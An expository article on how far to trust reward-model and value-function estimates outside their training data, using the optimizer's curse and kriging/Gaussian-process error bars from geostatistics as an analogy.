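# How far to trust learned reward and value estimates away from their training data

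## Learned value estimates and the data behind them

A learned value estimate is a trained model's numerical prediction of how good a situation, action or piece of text is. A reward model scores an outcome, such as a chatbot's answer to a question, while a value function predicts how much reward is still to come. Developers fit both to existing examples, then use them to judge cases that nobody has tried. Both produce a number in the same form whether or not the new case resembles those examples.

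In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns from rewards how to act. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. It chooses actions according to its policy, which gives a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to each action $a$ in each state $s$. For a robot arm, the state might be the joint angles and the action a set of motor currents. For a language model, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the policy is the probability the model gives to each possible response.

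### Reward models

The rules of a board game define the reward, but no such rules exist for a helpful answer, so developers learn the reward from annotators' choices. An annotator, who may be a person or an AI system, sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. People often find this much easier than writing an ideal answer.

The Bradley–Terry model turns these choices into scores. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and takes the chance that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ to be

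$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. To fit the scores, developers usually take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust the weights to minimise the average of the loss $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response is two points ahead, and 2.13 when it is two points behind. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

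Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also notes. A score of 7 means something only when compared with the score of another response to the same prompt. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the formula also assumes that preferences are transitive, that a single number determines them, that only the difference between two numbers matters, and that annotators have no individual effects. These assumptions often fail in practice. Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, defends the model with a narrower argument. Statisticians devised it for matching players in games, and he argues that a reward model, too, only needs to put responses in the right order. This is a weaker requirement, but the order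 must still be right for responses unlike any in the data.

### Value functions

A reward model judges one outcome. An agent that acts over many steps also needs to know where an action leads. The return from time $t$ is the sum of later rewards, each shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}.$$

The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away, which counts for 0.86 now if the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. The value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ for an agent that follows policy $\pi$. The action-value function $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. Both depend on the policy, so the correct values change when the policy changes.

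The second form of the return above, a reward plus the discounted return from the next step, gives the Bellman equation:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma V_\pi(s')\,\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Anyone who knows the values of all the states that can follow $s$ can compute the value of $s$. Temporal-difference learning uses this before any of the values are known. After each step it compares the current estimate $V(s)$ with $r + \gamma V(s')$ and moves $V(s)$ a little towards it. Suppose $V(s)$ is 5, the reward is 1, $V(s')$ is 6 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The target is then 6.4, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the new estimate is 5.14. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the usual name for this, bootstrapping, and its main attraction: the agent can learn from incomplete sequences of experience. The price is that the target is itself partly an estimate. If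 $V(s')$ had wrongly stood at 16, the target would have been 15.4, so an error at one state spreads to the states before it and can grow on the way.

### Where the examples come from

Training data covers some situations more thoroughly than others. In offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed log, each record holds a state, an action, the reward and the next state. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the policy in charge during data collection determines both the actions in the log and the states it reaches. In the industrial setting of *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025), that policy is unknown and could be any mixture of manual operation and supervisory control. Competent operators keep a plant near its normal settings, so their log has many records there and few or none at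 settings they had good reason to avoid, which is also where a wrong value estimate would do the most harm.

Reward models inherit a different bias. In the standard pipeline that Liu and colleagues describe, people write demonstrations of good answers, developers train a language model to imitate them, and annotators then compare responses that a model has generated. The comparisons cover the responses that model tended to write to the chosen prompts and leave out those it would almost never have produced. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, value functions in language-model training are usually trained on responses from the current policy. Those data are up to date, but they include few responses unlike the ones the policy currently tends to produce.

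The training data region is the part of the space that the examples cover. An input is out of distribution if the process that produced the examples would rarely or never have produced it. Training a policy against a reward model tends to generate such inputs, because the policy changes in response to the scores and starts to produce outputs that were rare or absent in the comparisons.

### Interpolation, extrapolation and two sorts of uncertainty

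Interpolation is prediction between measured points, and extrapolation is prediction beyond them. With one input, the boundaries are the ends of the measured range. If a plant has logged temperatures from 150 to 200 degrees, a prediction at 170 is interpolation and a prediction at 230 is extrapolation. With many inputs, the usual boundary is the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the data points.

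Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that this definition breaks down for modern models. They found that in a dataset with more than about a hundred dimensions, a new sample almost surely falls outside the hull of the old ones. The last hidden layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA language model, on which a developer might build a reward model, has 4,096 dimensions. If nearly every prediction is an extrapolation, including the many that are right, then calling a prediction an extrapolation doesn't help identify the risky ones. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that in the last hidden layer of typical networks, most test points do lie inside the hull. He also found that measures of how close a point lies to the training set tracked accuracy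 better than whether it lay inside the hull. The two papers disagree about the geometry, but neither supports relying on the hull. The definition also counts a point in a wide gap in the middle of the data as interpolation, even though no training data lies nearby. Closeness to the training data, which is a matter of degree, is more useful for judging how far to trust an estimate.

Distance from the training data affects only epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too few examples and which more examples would reduce. Noise is variation in the thing measured, such as disagreement between two careful annotators about the same pair, and it remains however many annotators are asked. A preference probability of 50% can reflect either. If a thousand people have compared two poems and split evenly, the 50% is well supported. But a reward model may also produce 50%, or even 90%, for poems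 unlike any that people have compared, because of how its weights happen to extrapolate. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to add error bars to reward models, points out that the standard method yields a single score and neglects epistemic uncertainty.

### What average accuracy leaves out

Developers usually check a learned model by measuring its accuracy on held-out examples, which they kept out of training. These come from the same process as the training examples, so the average weights each region by how often that process produces examples from it. If a region contains one in a hundred examples, getting all of them wrong lowers the average by at most one percentage point.

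*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example in which a model that fits well on average recommends a dose with no benefit. A treatment has a dose $t$ between 0 and 1. Its true benefit rises in a straight line from zero at dose 0 to a peak at dose $t_0$, then falls in a straight line back to zero at dose 1. In the case where $t_0 = 0.99$ and the peak benefit is 100, an analyst with unlimited, noiseless data spread evenly over all doses fits a straight line through the origin. Least squares gives a slope of $(1+t_0)/2 \times 100 = 99.5$, and the root-mean-square error is under 6 points on a scale of 100. The model's best dose is 1, with a predicted benefit of 99.5, but the true benefit there is zero. A second model fitted to fresh data would confirm the prediction, because it would have the same slope. Dose 1 is also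 within the range of the data. The model fails because a straight line is the wrong shape for doses above $t_0$, which make up only 1% of the data, and the dose with the highest predicted benefit is in that region.

The researchers concede that the drop from 100 to nothing is artificial, but their larger experiment is less so. They built a synthetic version of a programme that assigns refugees to cities, in which no assignment could do better than a random one. They then applied the usual method, which is to fit a model, optimise against it and evaluate the result with a model, and it gave estimated employment gains of around 60%. Of 55 *Management Science* papers they reviewed, 53 evaluated their policies in this way. The published gains are therefore unproven but not necessarily false, and one of the refugee-matching groups has since produced estimates that do not depend on a model.

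Something similar happens with reward models, whose accuracy seems to be informative mainly about the distribution on which it was measured. *RewardBench 2* (2025) introduced a set of held-out comparisons for ranking reward models and tested whether higher-ranked ones train better policies. Policies trained against reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 were about equally good. Performance dropped significantly when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy or had learned from different prompts. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that accuracy on the policy's own training prompts was a much better guide to which reward model would train the better policy than accuracy on RewardBench 2, which correlated negatively with policy performance.

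### Picking the highest score

There is a further problem, and it arises even when every score is right on average. Take five answers that are all truly worth 6 points, and a reward model whose errors on them are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point:

| Answer | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Error | +0.3 | −1.1 | +1.4 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
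| Score | 6.3 | 4.9 | 7.4 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The five scores average 5.96, so the model looks unbiased. But a system that returns the highest-scoring answer returns C and reports 7.4, even though C differs from the others only in its error. With normally distributed errors, the highest-scoring answer in a setup like this is overrated by 1.16 points on average.

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and it is closely related to what economists call the winner's curse. It weakens as the options' true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, report that the average disappointment with three equally good options is 0.85 standard deviations of the error. It falls to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and to 0.07 when they are three apart. (Their original paper gave 0.54 as 0.22 because of a simulation error.)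 The curse grows slowly with the number of options. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) bounds the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws by $\sqrt{2\log N}$, which is about 5.3 for a million draws.

The winner's curse is easy to measure when the selected option can be checked on new data. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) let language models rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that did better on a small test. With 16 test items, the final version's score exceeded its accuracy on fresh items by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the excess was only 1 to 5 points, because longer tests are less noisy. Scoring a response again doesn't similarly reduce a reward model's error on a response unlike its training data, because the model gives the same wrong score each time.

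The table also assumed that all five errors were equally large, which is the assumption most likely to fail away from the training data. Suppose answer E is unlike anything in the training set, so its error has a standard deviation of 3 while the other four stay at 1. E is no better than before, but it now gets the highest score more than a third of the time instead of a fifth, and when it does, its score is too high by about 3 points on average. Choosing the highest score favours the candidates with the least reliable estimates, provided their errors happen to be positive, and with enough candidates some will be.

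Mining companies face the same problem when they use rock samples from boreholes to estimate how rich an ore body is where nobody has drilled. Geologists drill where they expect ore, so the coverage is uneven. The company then digs where the estimates are highest, and so tends to dig where they are too high. Geostatistics grew out of this work, and its standard method, kriging, gives each estimate an expected error that depends on how far away the boreholes are. Users of a reward model also have to decide when to rely on a score far from the training data, but the training examples lie in a space with no agreed measure of distance, and the scores usually come with no error estimate.

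## How kriging computes error from distance

Around 1950, mines estimated the grade of a block of ore, the amount of metal per tonne, by averaging the samples from inside the block or along its edge. Danie Krige, a South African mining engineer, studied records from several orebodies and found that blocks with high estimates were on average poorer than estimated. For example, suppose two parallel tunnels each cross a stretch of rich ore, and the mine digs out everything between the two stretches. Because the true edge of the ore is irregular, the mine removes some poor rock and leaves some rich rock behind. Krige corrected the estimates by taking a weighted average of the block's own estimate and the mean grade of the whole orebody, using linear regression to set the weight.

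The same correction would work on a reward model's scores. Suppose the true values of a chatbot's answers have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's errors also have a standard deviation of 1. The regression gives equal weight to the score and the mean, so a score of 7.4 becomes 6.7. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3 instead, the score gets a weight of only 0.1, and 7.4 becomes 6.14. But it is hard to know how large the errors are for a particular answer.

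The French mathematician Georges Matheron solved that problem for mines in the 1960s by weighting each sample according to a model of how quickly ore grades become dissimilar with distance. The same model gives an expected squared error for each prediction, called the kriging variance. Matheron named the method after Krige. Noel Cressie writes in the National Research Council's *Geostatistical Analysis of Spatial Data* (1991) that a Soviet meteorologist, L. S. Gandin, independently developed a nearly identical framework.

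### Measuring how similarity fades

Kriging treats the orebody as one draw from a random field, which assigns a random value $Y(x)$ to every location $x$. The usual assumption is that the field is stationary. Its mean $\mu$ is the same everywhere, and the covariance between two places depends only on their separation $h$, so that it can be written $C(h)$. The semivariogram is half the variance of the difference between two places:

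$$\gamma(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}\big[Y(x+h)-Y(x)\big] = C(0) - C(h).$$

It is low where values are similar and rises as they become unrelated.

*A Statistical Learning View of Simple Kriging* (Siviero, Chautru and Clémençon, 2022) explains why the stationarity assumption matters so much. An ordinary regression has many independent examples of the relation it is meant to learn, but a geologist has only one orebody. Stationarity lets the geologist treat pairs from different parts of the orebody, each with its two samples 100 metres apart, as repeated draws of the same pair.

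Mohammadi (2026), in *Kriging and Gaussian processes*, sets out the standard procedure for estimating the semivariogram. The analyst takes every pair of samples, records the distance between them and computes half the squared difference of their values. The raw results are noisy, so the analyst groups pairs with similar distances and averages within each group. Suppose six boreholes stand in a line, 100 metres apart, with grades of 4, 5, 7, 8, 6 and 5 grams per tonne. They form fifteen pairs:

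| Separation (metres) | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean of half the squared difference | 1.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The average rises and then levels off, as expected. The low values at 400 and 500 metres come from only three pairs in total, so they mean very little. A real survey has far more samples, but its averages are also less reliable at long distances, where there are few pairs.

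The next step is to fit a smooth curve to these averages. A common choice is the exponential model,

$$\gamma(h) = \tau^2 + \sigma^2\big(1 - e^{-h/L}\big) \quad \text{for } h > 0,$$

with $\gamma(0)=0$. The level at which the curve flattens out, here $\tau^2+\sigma^2$, is the sill. The distance at which it does so is the range. Some models reach the sill exactly, but the exponential only approaches it, so geostatisticians often take the range to be the distance at which the curve gets to 95% of the sill. Without the $\tau^2$ term, that distance is about $3L$. The range parameter $L$ is therefore only about a third of the range.

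The jump $\tau^2$ at the origin, called the nugget, appears when two samples from almost the same spot still differ, either because the instrument is inaccurate or because the rock varies over distances shorter than the gaps between samples. Repeated measurements at one spot would average out the instrument error, but measuring the fine variation in the rock would require closer samples. The semivariogram alone isn't enough to separate the two causes if no two samples are close together.

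Analysts usually fit the curve by minimising the squared gaps between it and the averages, giving more weight to groups with more pairs. The National Research Council chapter cites a simulation study in which one such method usually did well, and never badly, compared with more elaborate methods such as maximum likelihood.

The model is needed because a curve that joins up the averages can imply a negative variance. Suppose the values A, B and C at three places each have a variance of 1, and the curve gives a correlation of 0.9 between A and B, 0.9 between B and C, and 0 between A and C. The variance of A − B + C would then be 3 − 3.6 = −0.6. Exponential curves and the other standard models never imply a negative variance for places on a map.

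### From the weights to the variance

Let $\mathbf{y}$ be the list of observed values and $x_0$ the place to predict. The matrix $\mathbf{C}$ holds the covariances between the observations, and the vector $\mathbf{c}$ holds the covariance of each observation with the target. Simple kriging assumes that the mean $\mu$ is known, and predicts how far the target lies from it by a weighted sum of the observations' own deviations. For weights $\boldsymbol\lambda$, the expected squared error is

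$$C(0) - 2\,\boldsymbol\lambda^\top\mathbf{c} + \boldsymbol\lambda^\top\mathbf{C}\,\boldsymbol\lambda.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\mathbf{C}\boldsymbol\lambda = \mathbf{c}$, so the best weights are $\mathbf{C}^{-1}\mathbf{c}$. Putting them back gives the prediction and its variance:

$$\hat{Y}(x_0) = \mu + \mathbf{c}^\top\mathbf{C}^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-\mu\mathbf{1}), \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{simple}} = C(0) - \mathbf{c}^\top\mathbf{C}^{-1}\mathbf{c}.$$

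As Siviero and colleagues note, the proof is the same as for the best predictor in linear regression. Without data, the variance is $C(0)$, the full variance of the field, and observations reduce it. The vector $\mathbf{c}$ measures how closely each observation relates to the target, and the matrix $\mathbf{C}^{-1}$ corrects for overlap among the observations.

The mean is seldom known. Ordinary kriging assumes only that it is constant, and requires the weights to sum to 1, so that the prediction is right on average whatever the mean is. The result is the same as estimating the mean from the data and putting the estimate into the simple kriging formula:

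$$\hat\mu = \frac{\mathbf{1}^\top\mathbf{C}^{-1}\mathbf{y}}{\mathbf{1}^\top\mathbf{C}^{-1}\mathbf{1}}, \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{ordinary}} = \sigma^2_{\text{simple}} + \frac{\big(1-\mathbf{1}^\top\mathbf{C}^{-1}\mathbf{c}\big)^2}{\mathbf{1}^\top\mathbf{C}^{-1}\mathbf{1}}.$$

The extra term is the variance added by having to estimate the mean. The bracket is the weight the prediction gives to the mean, and $1/(\mathbf{1}^\top\mathbf{C}^{-1}\mathbf{1})$ is the variance of the estimated mean. Close to the data, this weight is small and the two methods give nearly the same results.

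When the observations are noisy, the analyst adds the nugget $\tau^2$ to the diagonal of $\mathbf{C}$. Without a nugget, kriging reproduces each observation exactly and gives zero variance at that point. With a nugget of 0.25 and $\sigma^2=1$, a single observation leaves a variance of 0.20 even at the point where it was made.

Neither variance formula contains the measured values, which affect the variance only through the fitted semivariogram. A geologist can therefore compute the variance for a proposed set of boreholes before drilling any of them, but the absence of the measured values from the formulas is also a reason to doubt the result.

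### The same formulas as Gaussian process regression

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution. Gaussian process regression starts with a mean and a covariance function and conditions on the observed values. If the mean is known, the standard rule for conditioning a normal distribution gives exactly the simple kriging prediction and variance. If the analyst estimates the mean and accounts for the uncertainty in that estimate, the result is ordinary kriging.

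The two fields differ mainly in habits. Geostatisticians fit a semivariogram, whereas users of Gaussian processes usually choose the parameters that make the observed data most likely. Kriging needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it gives only an expected squared error. A Gaussian process gives a full distribution, so it can be used to compute the probability that the true value exceeds some threshold. Bayesian linear regression on a network's internal features, which is one way to put an error bar on a reward model, is also a Gaussian process.

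Siviero and colleagues point out that when the distributions are normal, the simple kriging prediction is the expected value of the target given everything observed. If the mean and covariances are also correct, a mine that digs where the predictions are highest avoids the winner's curse. On average, it will get the grade that kriging predicted, because each prediction already includes the correction that Krige made by hand. That is a strong condition, but no comparable result holds for a raw score from a reward model.

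### One observation, then two

For an exponential correlation $e^{-h/L}$ with a sill of 1, no nugget and a single observation at distance $h$, the simple kriging variance is $1-e^{-2h/L}$. Ordinary kriging has to give the observation a weight of 1, so its variance is $2(1-e^{-h/L})$.

| Distance from the observation | $L/2$ | $L$ | $3L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the observation | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
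| Simple kriging variance | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary kriging variance | 0.79 | 1.26 | 1.90 |

An observation removes a share of the variance equal to the *square* of the correlation, so its information fades faster with distance than the correlation does. At half the range parameter, the correlation is still 0.61, but the observation removes only 37% of the variance. At $3L$, the usual definition of the range for this model, it removes about 0.25%.

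Suppose the known mean is 6 and the observed value is 7.5. Simple kriging predicts 6.91 at distance $L/2$, 6.55 at $L$ and 6.07 at $3L$. If the field is Gaussian, the 95% interval at distance $L$ runs from about 4.7 to 8.4. Ordinary kriging predicts 7.5 at every distance because it has only one observation from which to estimate the mean. About half of its variance of 1.90 at $3L$ comes from the variation of the target, and about half comes from using one observed value in place of the mean.

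These numbers also depend on the correlation model. With the Gaussian model $e^{-h^2/2L^2}$, which describes a much smoother field, the simple kriging variance at $L/2$ is 0.22 instead of 0.63. At $3L$, the two models give nearly the same variance.

Suppose there are observations at 0 and $2L$ on a line. A target midway between them is a distance $L$ from the nearest observation, and so is a target at $3L$.

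| | Midway, at $L$ | Beyond the end, at $3L$ |
|---|---|---|
| Simple kriging weights | 0.32 and 0.32 | 0 and 0.37 |
| Simple kriging variance | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Ordinary kriging variance | 0.83 | 1.09 |

Kriging gives the midway target a lower variance than the target beyond the end because it has information from both sides. A rule based only on the distance to the nearest observation would treat the two targets alike. For the target beyond the end, the observation at 0 gets a weight of exactly zero because it adds no information to the nearer observation, so the variance is 0.86, the same as with one observation. In ordinary kriging, the far observation does help a little because it improves the estimate of the mean.

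The exact zero is specific to the exponential model in one dimension, but the effect is general. Goovaerts (2019), in *Kriging Interpolation*, gives an example with five observations on a map, two of which are close together and have a correlation of 0.85. One of these two is as far from the target as a third, isolated observation, but it gets less weight because its neighbour repeats most of its information. When Goovaerts moves the neighbour between that observation and the target, the observation's weight becomes negative. Simpler methods that weight each observation by its distance from the target don't account for this redundancy. A reward model's training set may well contain many near-copies of one kind of answer, and they would count for far less in judging a different kind of answer than you would expect from their number.

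### Far from every observation

As the target moves away from all the data, every entry of $\mathbf{c}$ shrinks to zero. The simple kriging prediction returns to the mean and its variance levels off at the sill. Ordinary kriging returns to the estimated mean, and its variance levels off at the sill plus the variance of that estimate. For a single observation the limit is 2. For the pair at 0 and $2L$ it is 1.57, and for 100 observations too far apart to be correlated it is 1.01. (These limits, too, assume no nugget.)

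Kriging predictions can return quickly to the estimated mean as distance from the data grows. *Gaussian Process Regression*, a textbook chapter, uses a correlation of $e^{-h^2}$, which is 0.37 at distance 1 but only about one ten-millionth at distance 4. The chapter says that nobody should trust extrapolations far outside the data, but that a Gaussian process at least behaves predictably there, which isn't always true of a regression on polynomial terms. A parabola through readings of 0, 1 and 0 at positions 0, 1 and 2 falls to −15 at position 5 and to −80 at position 10. Ordinary kriging on the same readings, with an exponential correlation and $L=1$, settles at the estimated mean of about 0.24.

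Engineers have the same need when they replace a slow simulation with a faster approximation, called a surrogate model, and want a value at a setting where the simulation fails or a test would be dangerous. In *Function Prediction at One Inaccessible Point Using Converging Lines*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2017) chose ordinary kriging for this job because their group had reported in an earlier study of surrogates that it avoids large errors at such points. It probably does so because its predictions return to the mean away from the data.

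Their own results show that kriging can avoid huge errors and still be inaccurate. They took a test function of eight variables, kept all the samples out of a region around one corner, and used kriging to predict the value at that corner from 18 samples. Over 100 different choices of the samples, the smallest error was 25%. They then placed the same number of samples on three straight lines leading towards the corner, applied kriging to each line separately and combined the predictions. The median error was 0.018%. One reason they give is that kriging has to estimate eight range parameters in eight dimensions but only one on a line. Another is that the function happens to be nearly linear along some of the lines, and the combined prediction gives more weight to the lines with the smallest variance. The method suits someone who needs a single value and can choose where to sample.

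Letting predictions return to the mean away from the data is safe only if the mean is a reasonable estimate there. *Composite Gaussian Process Models* (2013) gives an example with 17 observations of a function that is much lower on the left of its domain than on the right. Ordinary kriging with a single mean tends to pull predictions towards the overall average, even within the range of the data and especially far from the observations. *Quantifying the Quark Gluon Plasma* (2021) fits a Gaussian process with a mean of zero to 15 noisy points from a sloping wave. Many correlation lengths away from the points, the prediction returns to zero while the true function keeps climbing or falling. The paper concludes that robust extrapolation would need either a suitable mean function or a correlation model that isn't purely local, such as one with a repeating pattern.

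A better mean can greatly improve extrapolation. *Nuclear-physics-guided Gaussian Processes* (2026) compares Gaussian processes with a constant mean to ones whose mean comes from a physical model of the nucleus. Outside the region of the data, the constant-mean version's errors grew substantially as its predictions returned to the constant. The physics-based version was accurate and well calibrated, meaning that its errors were about as large as its error bars implied. The best constant-mean versions were nearly as accurate, but their error bars were less reliable. Much of the physics-based version's extrapolation came from the physical model, which the data corrected only where they were available.

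### What states and responses would need

The formulas can also be used with inputs that aren't geographic locations. Mohammadi notes that the inputs to a Gaussian process can come from a general space, possibly one with many dimensions. A developer could replace the boreholes with a robot's states or a chatbot's responses, but would first have to specify a distance measure, a correlation model and a mean.

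Boreholes have coordinates in metres, but a robot's state may combine angles, speeds and temperatures. The distance between two states then depends on how many degrees are treated as equal to one metre per second. Two pieces of text have no coordinates until a network assigns them some. The choice of distance determines which training examples count as near.

The correlation model has to describe how quickly true values diverge as that distance grows. For a value function, the developer can estimate this by comparing observed returns from pairs of states, with the randomness of the returns appearing as a nugget. This is harder for a reward model, because pairwise preferences don't provide a measured value for each response, so there are no squared differences to average. The developer would have to infer the scores and their correlations together. The model can also have too many parameters,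 since a separate range for each coordinate of a 4,096-dimensional representation means 4,096 ranges to estimate. The exponential formula is valid for straight-line distance in any number of dimensions, but some other measures of distance lead to the negative variances described above.

Computation is a lesser problem. The standard method's computing time grows with the cube of the number of observations, and its memory use with the square. With 100,000 training examples, the covariance matrix alone takes about 80 gigabytes. Mohammadi mentions established approximations that reduce these requirements.

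The mean may be the hardest of the three to supply, because it determines the prediction wherever there are no data. A reward model's scores have no natural zero to serve as the mean, and the average over the training data describes only the kinds of cases in the data. Most strings of words unlike the training responses are worse than those responses, so that average would overrate them. Similarly, if a plant's operators had avoided certain settings, an estimate that returned to the average of the plant's log would rate those settings as ordinary.

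## What the kriging error bar takes for granted

The kriging variance equals the expected squared error if the covariance model is correct, but much of that model has to be assumed because it can't be tested with the samples. Geostatisticians have studied what happens when these assumptions fail, and the same failures can affect an error bar on a reward model or a value function.

### Same spacing, different errors

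Suppose two places in an orebody each lie at the centre of a square with a borehole at every corner. The grades around the first place are 5.9, 6.0, 6.0 and 6.1 grams per tonne, and those around the second are 2, 4, 8 and 10. Ordinary kriging from these boreholes alone predicts 6 at both places and gives both predictions the same variance, although most geologists would trust the first prediction more.

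The grades affect the kriging variance only through the semivariogram, and stationarity allows only one semivariogram for the whole orebody. For this reason, Goovaerts (1998) warned in *Kriging Variance, Stationarity, and Cross-Validation*, an email to other geostatisticians, that people often misuse the variance as a measure of reliability. He wrote that the variability of the data usually changes across a study area, but users typically assume stationarity because they have too little data to split into smaller sets. He thought the kriging variance was informative only under peculiar conditions. Otherwise, he wrote, it only shows that more samples are needed where there are few, which people can tell without geostatistics.

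Lloyd and Atkinson (1999), in *Designing optimal sampling configurations with ordinary and indicator kriging*, compared kriging variances with actual errors on a map of a valley in the English Lake District. The map had a height every 5 metres, and they kept the heights on a coarser grid and predicted the rest. The kriging variance explained about 0.1% of the variation in the errors. This was a hard test, because on a regular grid most predicted points have similar arrangements of neighbours and so nearly the same kriging variance. But the standard errors were also too large with samples 10 metres apart, averaging 4.3 metres when the root-mean-square error was 2.2 metres.

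One reply is to compute the error bar from the nearby values. Da Rocha and Yamamoto (2000), in *Comparison Between Kriging Variance and Interpolation Variance as Uncertainty Measurements*, tested a measure that Yamamoto had proposed, the interpolation variance:

$$S^2(x_0) = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\big[\,y_i - \hat{Y}(x_0)\,\big]^2.$$

It is the average of the squared differences between the neighbouring values and the prediction, weighted by the ordinary kriging weights $\lambda_i$. For the two places above, it is 0.005 and 10. Negative weights could make it negative, so da Rocha and Yamamoto first add the size of the most negative weight to every weight, then rescale them to sum to 1.

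A study at the Capanema iron mine in Brazil used about 6,900 drillholes, predicting the iron and silica content of each from its neighbours. The interpolation variance correlated reasonably well with the actual errors, but the kriging variance did not correlate with them at all. Yet the 95% intervals from the interpolation variance contained the true value only 61% of the time for iron and 65% for silica, against 82% for both with the kriging variance. Both sets of intervals were too narrow, partly because the formula divided the standard deviation by the square root of the number of samples, which is right for the error of an average but not for a prediction at a single place. The interpolation variance was therefore better for ranking predictions by risk than for estimating how large their errors would be.

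Lloyd and Atkinson also tried indicator kriging, which estimates the probability that the value lies below each of several thresholds and derives a variance from those probabilities. This variance explained 72% to 80% of the variation in the method's errors, but the mean error at the 10-metre spacing was 7.2 metres instead of 1.3. When they tuned the method on a smaller area until its mean error fell to 2.6 metres, the relationship between variance and error disappeared. Some of the earlier relationship may have come from large errors that the method itself caused.

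Local values also help less as the target moves away from them. With a single observation, the interpolation variance is zero at every distance because the prediction equals the observation, while the ordinary kriging variance rises with distance to twice the sill.

A reward model's training data might include both short stories and computer programs. Changing one word of a story rarely matters much, but changing one character of a program can stop it from running. If the network places both edited texts equally far from the training examples, a Gaussian process with a single covariance function will give them similar error bars, even if the annotators' choices show that the quality of programs varies far more. Goovaerts mentions a partial remedy of rescaling the sill in each neighbourhood to match the variance of the data there, which leaves the predictions unchanged. A developer could do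 the same for stories and programs, but a response unlike any in the training data has no nearby data from which to estimate a sill.

### What dense data cannot settle

Suppose that a geologist can drill as many boreholes as she likes on one property, and wants error bars for the land next to it. Hao Zhang's 2004 paper *Inconsistent Estimation and Asymptotically Equal Interpolations in Model-Based Geostatistics* proved that, for a widely used family of models, no number of boreholes on that property would reveal the whole semivariogram.

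The Matérn family has three parameters: the sill $\sigma^2$, the range parameter $L$ and a smoothness $\nu$. The exponential model has $\nu = 1/2$, and the Gaussian model is the limit as $\nu$ grows. Zhang's theorem applies in one, two or three dimensions when the analyst knows $\nu$ and collects more and more observations within a fixed region. No method can then estimate the sill or the range parameter with an error that shrinks to zero. The data determine only the combination $\sigma^2/L^{2\nu}$, which for the exponential model is $\sigma^2/L$.

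The exponential model shows why. When $h$ is small, $1-e^{-h/L}$ is close to $h/L$, so the semivariogram starts as a straight line with slope $\sigma^2/L$. A model with a sill of 1 and a range parameter of 1 has the same slope as one with a sill of 4 and a range parameter of 4. On a line, with a known mean and no nugget, their simple kriging variances beyond the last observation are:

| Distance beyond the last observation | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
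|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sill 1, range parameter 1 | 0.0198 | 0.181 | 0.865 | 1.00 |
| Sill 4, range parameter 4 | 0.0200 | 0.195 | 1.57 | 3.97 |

These figures are the same whether ten observations or ten million lie behind the last one, because in this model only the last one affects predictions beyond it. Very close to the data, the two models agree to within about 1%. Far away, their variances are 1 and 4, so one error bar is twice as wide as the other. A sill of 100 with a range parameter of 100 would have the same slope, but far from the data its error bar would be ten times as wide as the narrower of these two.

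*Asymptotic analysis of maximum likelihood estimation of covariance parameters for Gaussian processes* (Bachoc, 2020) explains the impossibility with a short argument. Two models are *equivalent* on a region if they assign probability zero to the same sets of surfaces there. Zhang showed that Matérn models with the same value of the combination are equivalent on any bounded region. Take two such models, one with sill 1 and the other with sill 4, and suppose a method were certain to converge to the true sill as the data became denser. Under the first model, the surfaces that lead the method to 1 would have probability one. By equivalence, they would also have probability one under the second model, so the method would converge to 1 even when the true sill was 4.

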